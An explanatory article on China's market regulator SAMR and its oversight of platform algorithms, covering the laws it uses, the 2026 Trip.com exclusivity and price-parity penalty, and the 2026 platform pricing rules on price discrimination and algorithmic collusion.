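# China's State Administration for Market Regulation and its governance of algorithms

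## What SAMR is and which powers it has over algorithms

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 国家市场监督管理总局) is China's market and competition regulator. It registers companies, inspects food and consumer goods, polices prices and advertising, enforces the antitrust law and approves national standards. No statute puts it in charge of algorithms as such, but its authority covers them because online platforms, including shopping sites, travel agencies and freight apps, now use software for activities SAMR already regulated, such as setting prices and the terms on which merchants may sell. SAMR regulates that software through antitrust cases against platforms, rules on how platforms set prices, and national standards for AI.

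### Origin, names and leadership

In March 2018, China's national legislature approved a government reorganization that merged three agencies into SAMR. The State Administration for Industry and Commerce had registered businesses and policed their trading conduct, a quality-inspection administration had overseen product quality and standards, and the China Food and Drug Administration had covered food and medicines. The merged body opened on 10 April 2018, according to 人民日报 (2018), the party newspaper *People's Daily*. 中国政府网's *国家市场监督管理总局职能配置、内设机构和人员编制规定* (2018), which sets SAMR's duties and staffing, places it directly under the State Council, China's cabinet. It gives SAMR ministerial rank and 805 administrative posts at headquarters, a small number for a remit that includes both boilers and mergers.

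SAMR also took over antitrust enforcement, which three bodies had previously shared. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed mergers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, investigated antitrust violations that concerned prices, and the industry-and-commerce administration handled the rest. A supplier that offered a discount in return for an exclusive contract could fall under either of the last two. Gan Lin, then a deputy head of SAMR, told reporters in November 2018 that the merger had removed this overlap, according to 人民日报. Each body had also written its own procedures. Wu Zhenguo, who ran SAMR's antitrust bureau, described combining them in *美国律师协会专访中国国家市场监督管理总局反垄断局局长吴振国* (2021), an interview with the American Bar Association journal The Antitrust Source.

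Chinese government bodies often use more than one name, and at least two besides SAMR's own appear in its documents. National standards are published under the name of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC, 国家标准化管理委员会), which was a separate office before 2018 and is now a title SAMR uses externally, including in international standards organizations. An organization chart from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardization, shows that a SAMR vice minister, Deng Zhiyong, heads SAC and that two ordinary SAMR departments do its work. The State Anti-Monopoly Bureau is also SAMR under another name. The government set it up in November 2021 and gave its head vice-ministerial rank, which raised the standing of antitrust work. The 2018 rules had provided for a single antitrust department, whereas the 2026 chart has two for enforcement and a third for competition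 policy.

SAMR changed leaders in the summer of 2026. Luo Wen, its director since 2022, became Communist Party secretary of Hebei province at the end of July and formally gave up the directorship in August. The party named Liu Guiping secretary of SAMR's leadership group on 28 August, as reported in 新京报's *刘桂平任国家市场监管总局党组书记* (2026), and the State Council appointed him director on 2 September, according to Xinhua's *China appoints new head of top market regulator* (2026). Liu was president of China Construction Bank and a deputy governor of the central bank before he moved to the Tianjin city leadership.

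Most of the staff who enforce SAMR's rules work for local governments. Provinces, cities and counties have their own market regulators, which SAMR guides. In antitrust, the law lets SAMR authorize the provincial regulators to bring cases. Its rules on abuse of dominance, 国家市场监督管理总局's *禁止滥用市场支配地位行为规定* (2023), reserve for SAMR any case that crosses provincial borders, that is complex or nationally important, or that SAMR considers necessary to take itself. A large platform trades in every province, so a case against it almost always starts with SAMR, though SAMR may hand the investigation to a provincial regulator.

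### What platform algorithms do

When someone searches a travel site for a hotel in Chengdu, a *ranking algorithm* orders the results. It scores each hotel, typically on price, past sales, reviews and location, and sometimes also on what the hotel pays the platform, then sorts the list by score. Few customers scroll far, so a hotel that drops from the first screen to the fifth loses bookings even though it is still listed.

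A *traffic-allocation algorithm* distributes customers' attention, or "traffic", across the whole platform. It determines which merchants appear on the home page, which livestreams the app recommends, who gets a place in a promotion and, on a delivery or freight app, which driver sees which order. A *pricing algorithm* calculates the price from demand, the time of day, rivals' prices or data about the customer. Some pricing tools monitor other sites and automatically cut a merchant's price whenever they find a lower one.

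These programs concern a competition regulator because a platform can use one to enforce another. Instead of requiring a merchant by contract to offer its lowest price, a platform can let the merchant's ranking fall until the price comes down. 金 (2026), in *依法依规治理低价无序竞争*, a commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily*, accuses some platforms of using algorithmic rules and traffic allocation to force merchants into lowest-price contests and automatic price matching. The commentary is an official argument for tighter price law and gives no figures, so it is evidence of what the government objects to but not of how common the practice is.

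Under SAMR's supervision, the freight platform Huolala stopped using algorithms to push down freight rates, and its overall commission fell from about 11% to about 9%, according to 经济参考报's *价格法修改在即 整治“内卷式”竞争持续加码* (2026). SAMR says the lower commission is worth more than 1.3 billion yuan a year to drivers. These figures are SAMR's own, and it gave none for how much freight rates recovered.

### The four laws and what each requires

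SAMR can bring a case about an algorithm under four statutes. They differ greatly in what investigators have to prove.

The Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008, requires the most from investigators. Its central offense for platforms is abuse of a *dominant position*. The National People's Congress's *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2022)* (2022) defines a dominant position as the ability to control prices, quantities or other terms in a market, or to keep other firms out of it. Investigators therefore first have to define the market by establishing which goods or services compete with one another, and in which area. They do this mainly by asking what customers could switch to. A platform looks more powerful in a market defined narrowly as "online hotel booking" than in one defined as "all hotel sales", so much of the argument in such a case is about the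 market definition.

The law's factors for judging whether a firm is dominant include its market share, its financial and technical strength, how far other firms depend on it, and how hard it is to enter the market. The law also presumes dominance where one firm has at least half the market, two firms together have at least two-thirds, or three together have at least three-quarters, but it exempts any member of such a pair or trio with less than a tenth. If one platform has 60% of a market and the next has 8%, the presumption applies only to the first, although together they pass two-thirds. A firm may rebut the presumption with evidence.

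Dominance alone is legal. Investigators must also show that the firm abused it to eliminate or restrict competition, and Article 22 lists the forms of abuse. Several match well-known platform practices:

- An *exclusivity requirement*, a platform's demand that a merchant not sell through rival platforms, falls under the ban on forcing trading partners to deal only with oneself. In China people call it "choose one of two" (二选一).
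- *Algorithmic price discrimination* (大数据杀熟) means using data about customers to charge them different prices for the same thing on the same terms. It falls under the ban on treating trading partners differently when their conditions are equal.
- A *price parity requirement*, a demand that a merchant charge no less elsewhere ("lowest price across the internet", 全网最低价), has no item of its own. SAMR has to fit it under unreasonable trading terms or the catch-all clause.

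For all of these except the catch-all, the law prohibits only conduct "without justifiable reasons", which gives the platform a defense. A hotel site might argue that two guests paid different prices because one used a new-customer coupon.

The law's second branch covers agreements between firms, whether or not the firms are dominant. It applies to *algorithmic collusion*, in which competitors coordinate prices through shared data, software or platform rules. A platform also breaks the law if it organizes such an agreement among its merchants or gives it substantial help. The law is harder to apply when ten merchants' pricing tools each react to the same public data, because their prices may move together without the agreement, decision or "concerted practice" that the statute requires.

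Lawmakers added algorithms to the Anti-Monopoly Law in 2022. Article 9 now forbids firms to use data, algorithms, technology, capital or platform rules to carry out monopolistic practices, and Article 22 has a parallel sentence for dominant firms. Both clauses refer to practices that the law already prohibits, so they treat an algorithm as a means of committing an offense and do not create a new one. SAMR still has to define the market and prove dominance and abuse, but a platform cannot escape liability by pointing out that it applied pressure through software instead of a written contract. DigiChina's *Revised Law* (2022), an analysis from Stanford University, expected more than this wording supports. It expected the change to let SAMR penalize conduct that until then only guidelines from 2021 had prohibited, and to extend enforcement beyond the exclusivity cases that had led to large fines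 for Alibaba and Meituan.

The penalty is the reason to take on this burden. For abuse of dominance, SAMR orders the firm to stop, confiscates its illegal gains and fines it 1% to 10% of its previous year's sales. For a platform with sales of 50 billion yuan, the fine would be 500 million to 5 billion yuan.

The Anti-Unfair Competition Law applies to firms of any size. The legislature passed a revised version on 27 June 2025, which took effect on 15 October (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Lawmakers adopt revised law on fair market practices*, 2025). The law forbids firms to use data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to obstruct or disrupt another firm's online service. It also forbids platforms to force merchants, openly or in disguised form, to sell below cost under the platform's pricing rules. To enforce this second ban, SAMR has to prove compulsion, a price below the merchant's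 cost and harm to market order. It therefore still has to examine the merchant's accounts, but it does not have to define the market.

The E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, comes closest to regulating algorithms directly. A platform that shows search results based on a customer's personal traits must also offer results that are not based on them, and it must label paid placements as advertising. Article 35 forbids platforms to use agreements, rules or technical means to put unreasonable restrictions on merchants' sales, prices or dealings with others. SAMR has to show only that the restriction was unreasonable, not that the platform is dominant. However, the maximum fine is 2 million yuan, which is trivial for a national platform. SAMR has collected far more from platforms without using antitrust law. In the first half of 2026, it took 3.597 billion yuan in penalties from seven platforms,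 but these were for tolerating "ghost takeaways", food sellers that hide behind fake premises or licenses, which have little to do with ranking or pricing.

This law may soon cover more than platforms and their merchants. In July 2026, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment of 20 provisions that would extend it to other participants in the platform economy and give regulators more tools, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft amendment to e-commerce law* (2026). *China Moves to Govern the Platform Economy It Built* (2026), an opinion piece from China Economic Net, lists automated shopping agents among the developments that the current law does not adequately cover.

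The Price Law, which dates from the 1990s, prohibits price-fixing, misleading prices, and sales below cost that aim to drive out competitors or monopolize a market. To act against below-cost sales, SAMR must establish both the cost and the aim. The law also prohibits price discrimination, but only between businesses, so it does not cover a consumer who pays more than a neighbor for the same room. The Anti-Monopoly Law's term "trading counterparties" can include consumers, but that law applies only if the seller is dominant.

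A revision of the Pricing Law is under way. It mainly targets what officials call *involution-style competition* (内卷式竞争), price wars that the government considers destructive. The draft would also bar firms from using data and algorithms for improper pricing, as China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* highlights. On 16 October 2026 the State Council approved the draft in principle and decided to send it to the legislature, according to 第一财经's *国常会：要持续规范平台经济领域价格竞争行为，引导企业不断提升产品和服务价值* (2026). The old text applies until the legislature passes the revision. The commentary by 金 concedes that regulators will find it hard to tell a price cut that comes from better technology from one that ignores cost in order to remove a rival, because the price looks the same in both cases.

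### Where other agencies come in

SAMR shares the regulation of algorithms with several ministries. The one with the closest remit is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It leads on online content and runs the register in which companies file their recommendation algorithms, under provisions it issued jointly with SAMR and two other ministries in 2022. The CAC requires providers to describe their algorithms and keep them within certain rules, while SAMR usually acts later, once an algorithm has affected a price or a merchant. Their responsibilities overlap on algorithmic price discrimination, which is both a misuse of personal data in a recommendation system and a pricing offense.

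SAMR shares responsibility for prices with the NDRC. The NDRC makes price policy and manages the prices that the state still sets, while SAMR inspects what companies charge and punishes violations. Neither can rewrite the rules alone. They published the first draft of the new Price Law together in July 2025, with a joint explanation that Changhao (2025) presented in English in *Translation*. Both agencies therefore work from the same statute when the NDRC studies price wars and SAMR fines platforms for them.

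The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecommunications and internet services and promotes the software and AI industries. It overlaps with SAMR mainly in standards. MIIT and its research institutes have much of the technical expertise and do much of the drafting, but a text becomes a national standard only when SAMR, acting as SAC, approves it. MIIT also supervises the conduct of internet companies, so either agency can handle a dispute in which one platform blocks another's links.

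The draft E-Commerce Law addresses this crowding only in general terms. According to Xinhua, it calls for consistent oversight of online and offline business and closer cooperation between departments.

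## The Trip.com decision of 2026 and the platform cases before it

SAMR has brought its largest cases against platforms under the Anti-Monopoly Law. The first cases concerned exclusivity requirements that platforms openly imposed on merchants, while the 2026 Trip.com case concerned requirements that the company enforced largely through search rankings and pricing software.

### The exclusivity cases of 2021 and 2022

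On 10 April 2021, SAMR fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan for forbidding merchants to sell through rival platforms. The fine equaled 4% of Alibaba's 2019 domestic sales and was about three times China's previous record antitrust fine, imposed on the chipmaker Qualcomm in 2015. *182亿反垄断处罚决定抢先看* (解, 2021), a lawyer's note from the day of the decision, explains SAMR's reasoning. SAMR defined the market as online retail platform services in China after considering the alternatives available to both merchants and shoppers, because a platform serves both groups and each uses it to reach the other.

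In October 2021 SAMR fined Meituan, a food-delivery platform, 3.44 billion yuan, or 3% of its sales, for similar conduct. That year it also blocked a merger in game streaming and ended exclusive licensing in online music, according to the State Anti-Monopoly Bureau's (国家反垄断局) annual report, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*. The bureau's next report, *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2022)*, adds a case against CNKI, an academic database, for exclusive deals and unfairly high prices, and mentions continued supervision of Alibaba and Meituan. *A costly trip*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, nevertheless calls the Trip.com decision SAMR's first significant action against a technology company since 2021.

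### From complaints to an investigation

Trip.com Group runs Ctrip (携程), China's largest online travel platform, and owns another travel site, Qunar. In 2021, the year of the Alibaba fine, a complainant accused the company of exclusivity requirements, and it replied that it firmly opposed such requirements, according to 首席商业评论's *携程51.79亿罚单背后，更值得思考的3个问题* (2026), a business commentary that draws on reporting by the magazine Caixin.

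In 2025 SAMR received many more complaints from hotels, industry associations and competing platforms. Guizhou province's market regulator summoned Trip.com in August over exclusivity and interference with merchants' prices. Zhengzhou's regulator did the same in September over unreasonable restrictions on merchants' dealings and prices, Xinhua reported. Neither warning carried a fine. Hotel booking was Trip.com's largest source of income, and 首席商业评论 suggests that the company had little reason to give up a profitable practice while the only consequence was a meeting with officials.

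SAMR opened its investigation on 14 January 2026. It drew antitrust staff from regulators around the country and sent them to more than ten provinces. In more than five months, the team analyzed over 10,000 gigabytes of data from computers, cloud servers and business systems, according to 人民日报's *从三个“第一”复盘携程垄断案始末* (2026). Investigators also read technical documents and the algorithms' code, and brought in outside experts.

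Trip.com's contracts recorded only part of what it demanded from hotels. An early version of the agreement required top-tier hotels to sell all their online rooms through Trip.com. The company later deleted the word "all" but continued to demand exclusivity, according to 虎嗅网's *携程因滥用市场支配地位被罚没51.79亿元，创OTA行业反垄断最高纪录* (2026). Account managers explained the requirement orally. To prove the offense, SAMR therefore had to show how the platform treated hotels that disobeyed.

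### Market power and the three hotel tiers

SAMR defined the market as online hotel booking platform services in China. Trip.com's share exceeded 50%, the level at which the law presumes dominance, in every year from 2020 to 2025, whether measured by the value of bookings or by revenue. By value, it ranged from 53.5% to 59.1%, according to the Caixin figures in 首席商业评论. SAMR also counted the company's ticket and holiday businesses as an advantage because they brought customers to the hotel site, but the finding of dominance did not depend on them.

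Some hotels had few alternatives to Trip.com. A hotel operator in Sichuan told People's Daily that Trip.com supplied 80% to 90% of the hotel's online orders and that other platforms had brought too few to matter.

Trip.com divided hotels into three tiers and gave each a different share of customers' attention:

| Tier | Traffic | Commission | What the hotel had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special (特牌) | Most | 15% | Sell through no rival platform |
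| Gold (金牌) | Less | 12% | Charge at least 20 yuan or 5% less on Trip.com than on rival platforms |
| Unlabeled (无牌) | Least | 10% | Charge no more on Trip.com than on rival platforms |

Hotels in the special tier paid the highest commission and gave up every other platform, yet many accepted these terms to rank higher in search results. One Beijing hotel rose from below 2,000th to around 200th after it joined the gold tier in June 2025. Because hotels depended on their ranking, the threat of losing a tier was also effective. Trip.com used software and manual checks to look for special-tier hotels on competing sites. When it found one, it first told the hotel to remove the listing. If the hotel refused, Trip.com reduced its traffic, withdrew its benefits and finally took away its label.

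More than 90% of special-tier hotels complied, according to 新京报's *反垄断亮剑！携程被罚没51亿余元，首破“全网最低价”潜规则* (2026). SAMR treated this as forcing trading partners to deal only with Trip.com, the same offense as in the Alibaba and Meituan cases. It objected to the effect on competing platforms as well as the loss to the hotels. Trip.com offered the special tier to the hotels with the most sales and the best service, so a competing platform could not list many of the hotels that guests most wanted.

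### How the pricing software worked

For hotels that also sold elsewhere, Trip.com enforced its price requirement with a "price-adjustment assistant" (调价助手), later renamed the "AI business assistant". The software looked up a hotel's prices on competing platforms. If the Trip.com price was not low enough, it reduced that price in the hotel's account without waiting for the hotel to confirm. A second tool, 挂牌通, also changed prices, and staff could make changes by hand.

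Under the 5% rule, a gold-tier hotel that sold a room for 100 yuan on Meituan could charge at most 95 yuan for it on Trip.com. One hotel said that it had charged 98 yuan in this situation and that Trip.com deducted the extra 3 yuan, according to 新黄河's *携程为何挨了最重的罚，原因曝光* (2026). Trip.com took such deductions from an "order reserve fund", money that hotels had deposited with the platform.

Because of the deduction, the hotel gained nothing by refusing. At a 12% commission, a room sold for 95 yuan brings the hotel 83.60 yuan. A room sold for 98 yuan brings 86.24 yuan, or 83.24 yuan after the 3 yuan deduction. When the price fell from 100 to 95 yuan, the hotel lost 4.40 yuan, while Trip.com lost only 0.60 yuan in commission.

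The rule also made it hard for another platform to compete by charging hotels less. If a rival cut its commission and a hotel passed on the saving by lowering its price there from 100 to 95 yuan, the hotel then had to charge about 90 yuan on Trip.com, which would still be cheaper for guests.

Hotels said they could not control the software. A guesthouse in Yunnan counted more than 100 price changes in a month, with checks at around 9:00, 10:00, 12:00, 14:00 and 18:00 and more after midnight. Another hotel said Trip.com had switched the assistant on nine times without permission and cut a holiday price from 480 to 130 yuan. Operators told 新京报 that the tool only ever lowered prices. These are individual complaints, mostly from state media, and they do not establish how often cuts as large as the one to 130 yuan occurred. SAMR did find, more generally, that Trip.com reduced prices without hotels'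 consent.

SAMR classed the price requirement as an unreasonable trading condition, the first time it had punished a price parity requirement as an abuse of dominance. Shi Jianzhong, a law professor and deputy head of the State Council's antitrust advisory group, told 央视新闻 in *被罚51.79亿元！携程垄断案创下三个“第一”意味什么* (2026) that the authorities had mostly handled such demands in online travel under the E-Commerce Law or as contract disputes. New pricing rules have banned these demands for platforms of any size since April 2026, but much of Trip.com's conduct predated the rules, and the Anti-Monopoly Law allowed far larger penalties.

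### Trip.com's defenses

Trip.com argued that low prices benefited consumers. It also argued that the requirement prevented free-riding, in which a hotel uses one platform's marketing to attract a guest and then offers the guest a lower price on another site, which earns the commission. If this happened often enough, no platform would want to pay for advertising.

SAMR rejected both arguments. It said short-term prices are not the only measure of consumer welfare. It also said the requirement distorted prices, took pricing decisions away from hotels and set off a race to the bottom in price and quality. Jiao Haitao, a law professor quoted by 新黄河, adds that the requirement also hurts guests on other platforms, since a hotel cannot easily offer them a lower price and may raise prices on those platforms to recover what it lost on Trip.com.

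The free-riding defense is the stronger of the two, but SAMR's reasons, as Slaughter and May summarize them, deal mainly with the other one. The defense does not fit the gold tier well, because Trip.com could stop guests from leaving for a cheaper site by matching other sites' prices, without being 5% lower. It works better for the unlabeled tier, which only had to match prices. Courts elsewhere have not fully settled the matter either. In 2024 the European Court of Justice refused to exempt Booking.com's parity clauses automatically as necessary to its business, but it left their effect on competition to be judged case by case.

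It is also unclear how much of the fall in hotels' income the requirement caused. Operators told Bloomberg (*Hotels allege predatory pricing, forced exclusivity in Trip.com antitrust probe*, 2026) that constant discount campaigns had driven room rates in Zhejiang down to levels last seen more than a decade earlier. But the same article also points to a glut of rooms and cautious travelers. Hotel capacity in some areas, such as Yunnan, had tripled since the pandemic, which would have depressed prices even without the software.

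### The penalty and the dispute over illegal gains

SAMR announced its decision on 25 July 2026. It ordered Trip.com to stop both practices and fined it 3.521 billion yuan, or 7.5% of its 2025 sales in China. It also confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains, bringing the total to 5.179 billion yuan. Separately, Trip.com had to return about 122 million yuan that it had deducted from hotels' reserve funds. The company had presented its case to SAMR during the investigation but gave up its right to a formal hearing.

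No platform had paid so high a percentage for abuse of dominance, though Alibaba paid a much larger sum. SAMR cited the nature, extent and duration of the conduct, and its own inability to calculate some of the illegal gains. The penalty was still modest relative to the company's earnings. The fine and confiscation together came to about 16% of Trip.com's 2025 net profit, which 虎嗅网 puts at 33.294 billion yuan, although the conduct had lasted since 2020.

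The Trip.com case was the first platform abuse case in which SAMR confiscated illegal gains. SAMR could identify the bookings for which Trip.com had reduced the price from the software's records, and it confiscated the commission on them. It could not determine which bookings resulted from exclusivity, because a special-tier hotel might have sold many of the same rooms on Trip.com even if it had been free to list elsewhere. The confiscation therefore covers only the price requirement. SAMR had also been unable to isolate the bookings or sales due to exclusivity in the Alibaba and Meituan cases.

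Slaughter and May question whether the whole commission was an illegal gain. At the same 12% commission, Trip.com would earn 11.40 yuan on the room that the software cut from 98 to 95 yuan. If the guest would otherwise have booked on Meituan, Trip.com gained the full 11.40 yuan. If the guest would have booked on Trip.com at 98 yuan anyway, the company would have earned 11.76 yuan, so the cut lost it 0.36 yuan. SAMR's method counts 11.40 yuan in both cases. It probably overstates the gain from the bookings it covers, but the alternative would require SAMR to estimate what each guest would have done. Trip.com accepted the decision, so a court is unlikely to settle the question in this case.

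Trip.com may also have to pay damages. Before the decision, an association of guesthouses in Yunnan said it intended to sue. There is a precedent. After the Alibaba case, the rival retailer JD.com recovered 1 billion yuan from Alibaba in December 2023.

### What Trip.com changed

On the day of the decision, Trip.com published 19 corrective measures. It said it would abolish the special and gold tiers, stop demanding exclusivity or the lowest price, and build new systems for traffic and commissions. It withdrew 挂牌通 and promised to delete the contract terms that let it change hotels' prices. 新京报's *携程发布处罚整改公告* (2026) also lists an end to forced participation in promotions and stronger internal antitrust controls.

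The AI business assistant was removed in March 2026, four months before the decision, but this did not entirely end the pressure on hotels. Some account managers continued to suggest price changes verbally, according to media reports cited by 首席商业评论. Staff still had sales targets, and regulators have more difficulty tracing conversations than software logs.

There is little evidence of the wider effects. The measures commit Trip.com to a new way of distributing traffic, but hotels will benefit only if they can list on other platforms without dropping in Trip.com's search results. That depends on the design of the new ranking system. The announcement did not specify that design or the new commission rates. SAMR has said it will supervise the changes.

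### Routine supervision or a campaign?

Critics of Chinese regulation, including legal scholars, often describe it as campaign-style enforcement (运动式执法). On this view, regulators tolerate a practice for years, punish it severely once the national leadership makes it a priority, and then move on. Companies therefore learn more about their legal risk from political speeches than from the law, and illegal conduct continues between campaigns.

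The timing of the large platform cases supports much of this criticism. SAMR's antitrust report for 2021 opens by presenting the year's work as carrying out the leadership's decision to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". By 2026 the priority was curbing involution-style competition. China's leaders called for action against it at their annual economic conference in December 2025, and SAMR opened the Trip.com case the following month. When SAMR announced the penalty, it also accused the company of worsening such competition. The conference cannot fully explain the case, since the complaints and the two local warnings came before it. But Trip.com's conduct dated from 2020, and the public accusation of 2021 led to no penalty from SAMR, even though the agency was then punishing Alibaba for the same offense.

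Officially, supervision of platforms is now routine. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) describes a system of guidance before violations, regular oversight of business and punishment afterwards. Shi Jianzhong cites the speed of the Trip.com case, about six months, as evidence that antitrust enforcement has become an ordinary tool of government. The CNKI case and the continued supervision of Alibaba and Meituan in 2022 also support this account, because they show that work on platforms continued after the first fines.

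Speed is weaker evidence of routine supervision, since a campaign can also move fast. The disagreement is about how SAMR chooses its cases and when it starts them. The record fits a middle position, in which lower-level supervision has become fairly continuous but the largest fines have still come when the leadership was pressing for action. Future cases will be a better test. A commentary in 人民日报 the day after the decision said that platforms in food delivery and online freight also profit while merchants and workers are squeezed. If supervision is routine, SAMR should pursue any abuses in those sectors even after officials stop mentioning involution-style competition in their speeches.

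SAMR's merger reviews depend less on political timing, because they normally begin when companies notify SAMR of a deal. In October 2026, SAMR was reviewing a deal in the market for delivery-aggregation platforms, which let a shop send its orders to several courier services. Xie Fang, deputy head of one of SAMR's antitrust departments, said on 10 October that the review would continue and that SAMR would make more use of public hearings in important cases, 每日经济新闻 reported. In the reported remarks, Xie did not name the companies or announce an outcome. The stated aims were to protect competition, small merchants and couriers, and to prevent involution-style competition, so SAMR's routine work also reflects the year's political priority.

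## The rules on algorithmic pricing and price discrimination

SAMR could use the Anti-Monopoly Law against Trip.com because the company held more than half of its market. Most platforms and merchants that use pricing software have no such market share, so SAMR relies on rules that apply to firms of any size. The most detailed are the Rules on Pricing Conduct of Internet Platforms (互联网平台价格行为规则), which SAMR, the NDRC and the CAC issued on 9 December 2025. They took effect on 10 April 2026 and remain in force for five years. The agencies wrote the 29 articles to spell out what existing laws require, according to the 环球网 news report *三部门联合出台新规* (2025).

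### Earlier bans on price discrimination

The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which SAMR co-signed with the CAC, already addressed algorithmic price discrimination. Article 21 applies to companies that use recommendation algorithms and sell to consumers. It forbids them from using algorithms to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on customers' preferences, buying habits or similar traits.

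Wang Xiaoye's law journal article *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换* (2026) places this ban among several others. The 2021 Personal Information Protection Law forbids unreasonable price differences in automated decisions that use personal data. A 2024 State Council regulation on consumer rights forbids sellers from charging customers different prices for the same product or service, on the same terms, without their knowledge. As worded, the 2024 ban does not require regulators to show that the seller used an algorithm or personal data.

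SAMR and the CAC included another ban in their rules on platform terms, in force since 1 February 2026, as Xin reports in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*. These rules, the *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), cover the standard terms that a platform writes in advance for all its users, but not agreements it negotiates individually, such as a contract with a single hotel chain.

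### What the 2026 pricing rules prohibit

The pricing rules forbid platforms and merchants from using data, algorithms or platform rules to set different prices for the same product on equal terms without the consumer's knowledge. The ban covers prices based on information such as a person's willingness or ability to pay, preferences or habits. Platforms also may not discriminate on price against merchants.

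The rules allow some price differences. A seller that charges customers differently must display its pricing rules prominently and keep them up to date, according to *China’s new internet platform pricing rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Allen & Gledhill. If prices change with demand or the time of day, the seller must explain which factors change them. A seller that adds a surcharge to a fixed base price must show the two amounts separately.

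Other provisions protect merchants from the kind of pressure that Trip.com put on hotels. A platform may not force a merchant, directly or indirectly, to:

- lower prices or join promotions;
- charge no more on the platform than through any other sales channel;
- switch on automatic price matching or automatic price cuts.

The rules also list the usual ways platforms pressure merchants, including higher fees, deductions from deposits, reduced traffic, lower search rankings and a lower weight in the algorithm. Trip.com's price-adjustment tool and its deductions from hotels' reserve funds would closely fit this list. Merchants may still choose to use price-matching software, and the rules exempt business models that require the platform to set uniform prices.

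Search rankings are harder to judge because a travel site may reasonably rank cheap hotels above expensive ones, since guests want low prices. A hotel that raises its price from 300 to 400 yuan could therefore fall in the results without any coercion. But if the hotel keeps its price at 300 yuan and falls only after it offers the room for 280 yuan on another site, the platform is probably punishing it. Investigators need the ranking history and the rival site's prices to tell these cases apart.

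Article 24 should make such records easier to obtain. It requires platforms to set up a pricing compliance system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation adopted rules on internet platform pricing behaviour*. Allen & Gledhill list compliance duties that include preserving pricing and transaction data, cooperating with SAMR, appointing price supervisors and opening complaint channels. Platforms must also meet any algorithm-filing and security-assessment requirements that apply to them.

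In June 2026, seven agencies, including SAMR, the CAC and MIIT, issued an action plan for 2026 to 2028 on relations between large platforms and smaller firms. The plan calls for better rules on traffic, more transparent algorithms and a way for platforms and merchants to negotiate over important matters, 第一财经 reported. It aims to "promote" transparency (推动平台算法透明化), which sets a direction for officials without specifying what platforms must publish. The pricing rules are more specific and already require platforms to disclose their ranking and recommendation rules to participating merchants.

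### Collusion through algorithms

Article 16 of the pricing rules bans platforms and merchants from using platform rules, data or algorithms to collude on prices. Summaries of the rules differ on which ban exempts services that a platform offers free over the long term. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation rules on internet platform pricing behaviour* applies the exemption to the collusion ban, whereas the law firm Allen & Gledhill applies it to the ban on below-cost sales. The law firm's reading makes more sense, because a free service is sold below cost but involves no collusion.

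SAMR's antitrust compliance guidelines for platforms, the *互联网平台反垄断合规指引* (2026), explain what it regards as collusion. The law firm Gibson Dunn's review *Antitrust in China* dates them to 13 February 2026. The guidelines give short examples of eight risks: collusion between platforms through algorithms, helping merchants to collude, unfairly high fees, below-cost sales, blocking of competitors, exclusivity requirements, price parity requirements and unequal treatment.

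In the guidelines' example on algorithms, two competing platforms use software to adopt the same pricing method and commission rate. The guidelines warn competitors against exchanging sensitive information through shared data pools, cloud storage or AI, and against coordinating dynamic pricing, traffic allocation or product rankings. In another example, a platform signs similar price-adjustment agreements with rival merchants, which helps them exchange information and arrive at the same prices.

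All of these examples involve communication, information exchange or coordination. They do not cover pricing programs that learn separately that undercutting one another is unprofitable. Suppose two hotels both charge 400 yuan, and each one's software matches any price cut within a minute. Neither can win many guests by charging 380 yuan, so both programs may learn to stay at 400. Wang notes that the economist Jean Tirole has warned of this kind of tacit collusion. Similar prices alone would not prove that the hotels colluded.

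The guidelines are not binding. They encourage platforms to check their algorithms for discriminatory design, excessive price adjustments and shared pricing strategies, to correct or withdraw risky algorithms, and to keep complete audit records. Platforms have some reason to comply, because SAMR may consider a genuine compliance program when it investigates. The guidelines also warn that a price parity requirement imposed by a platform without a dominant position may amount to a monopoly agreement.

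### Two prices for one hotel room

Suppose a frequent customer and a new customer look up the same hotel room, for the same night, at the same moment. The frequent customer sees 500 yuan and the new customer sees 440. The frequent customer sends screenshots to the regulator.

The screenshots show a price difference of 60 yuan but not its cause. The platform may offer every new customer a 50-yuan coupon, which would explain all but 10 yuan. The rest could come from a second coupon, a price change due to demand that had not yet appeared on both phones, or an algorithm that predicted the frequent customer would pay more. Investigators must also find out whether the hotel or the platform set each part of the price.

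What they must then prove depends on the law they use:

| | Anti-Monopoly Law | 2022 provisions | 2026 pricing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant position | Yes | No | No |
| Harm to competition | Yes | No | No |
| Price based on customer's traits or data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer did not know | No | No | Yes |
| Platform's likely defense | The difference was justified | The difference was reasonable | The customer knew, or the terms were not equal |

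Under SAMR's guidelines, differences in trading history, personal preferences and buying habits do not make customers' trading conditions different. The platform therefore could not defend itself under the Anti-Monopoly Law by arguing that a frequent customer and a new one are not in equal positions. It would have to justify the coupon, and a promotion within a reasonable period is a possible justification. The fact that competitors do the same generally is not.

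Under the 2022 provisions, investigators do not have to address market power or competition, but they must examine the system to show that it used the customer's traits. They must also show that the resulting difference was unreasonable. A coupon for every new customer would probably be allowed, but one that software gives only to people predicted to leave unless they get a discount is more doubtful, because it has the same effect as charging loyal customers more.

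Under the 2026 rules, it also matters what the customer knew. If the platform clearly displayed its new-customer offer, the 50-yuan coupon is probably lawful. A statement in the terms of service that "prices may vary" would be a weaker defense, since the rules require prominent disclosure. Even clear disclosure may not be enough under the 2022 provisions, which prohibit unreasonable price differences whether or not the customer knows about them. The 2024 consumer regulation may be the easiest to apply to a secret price difference, because it does not mention the customer's data.

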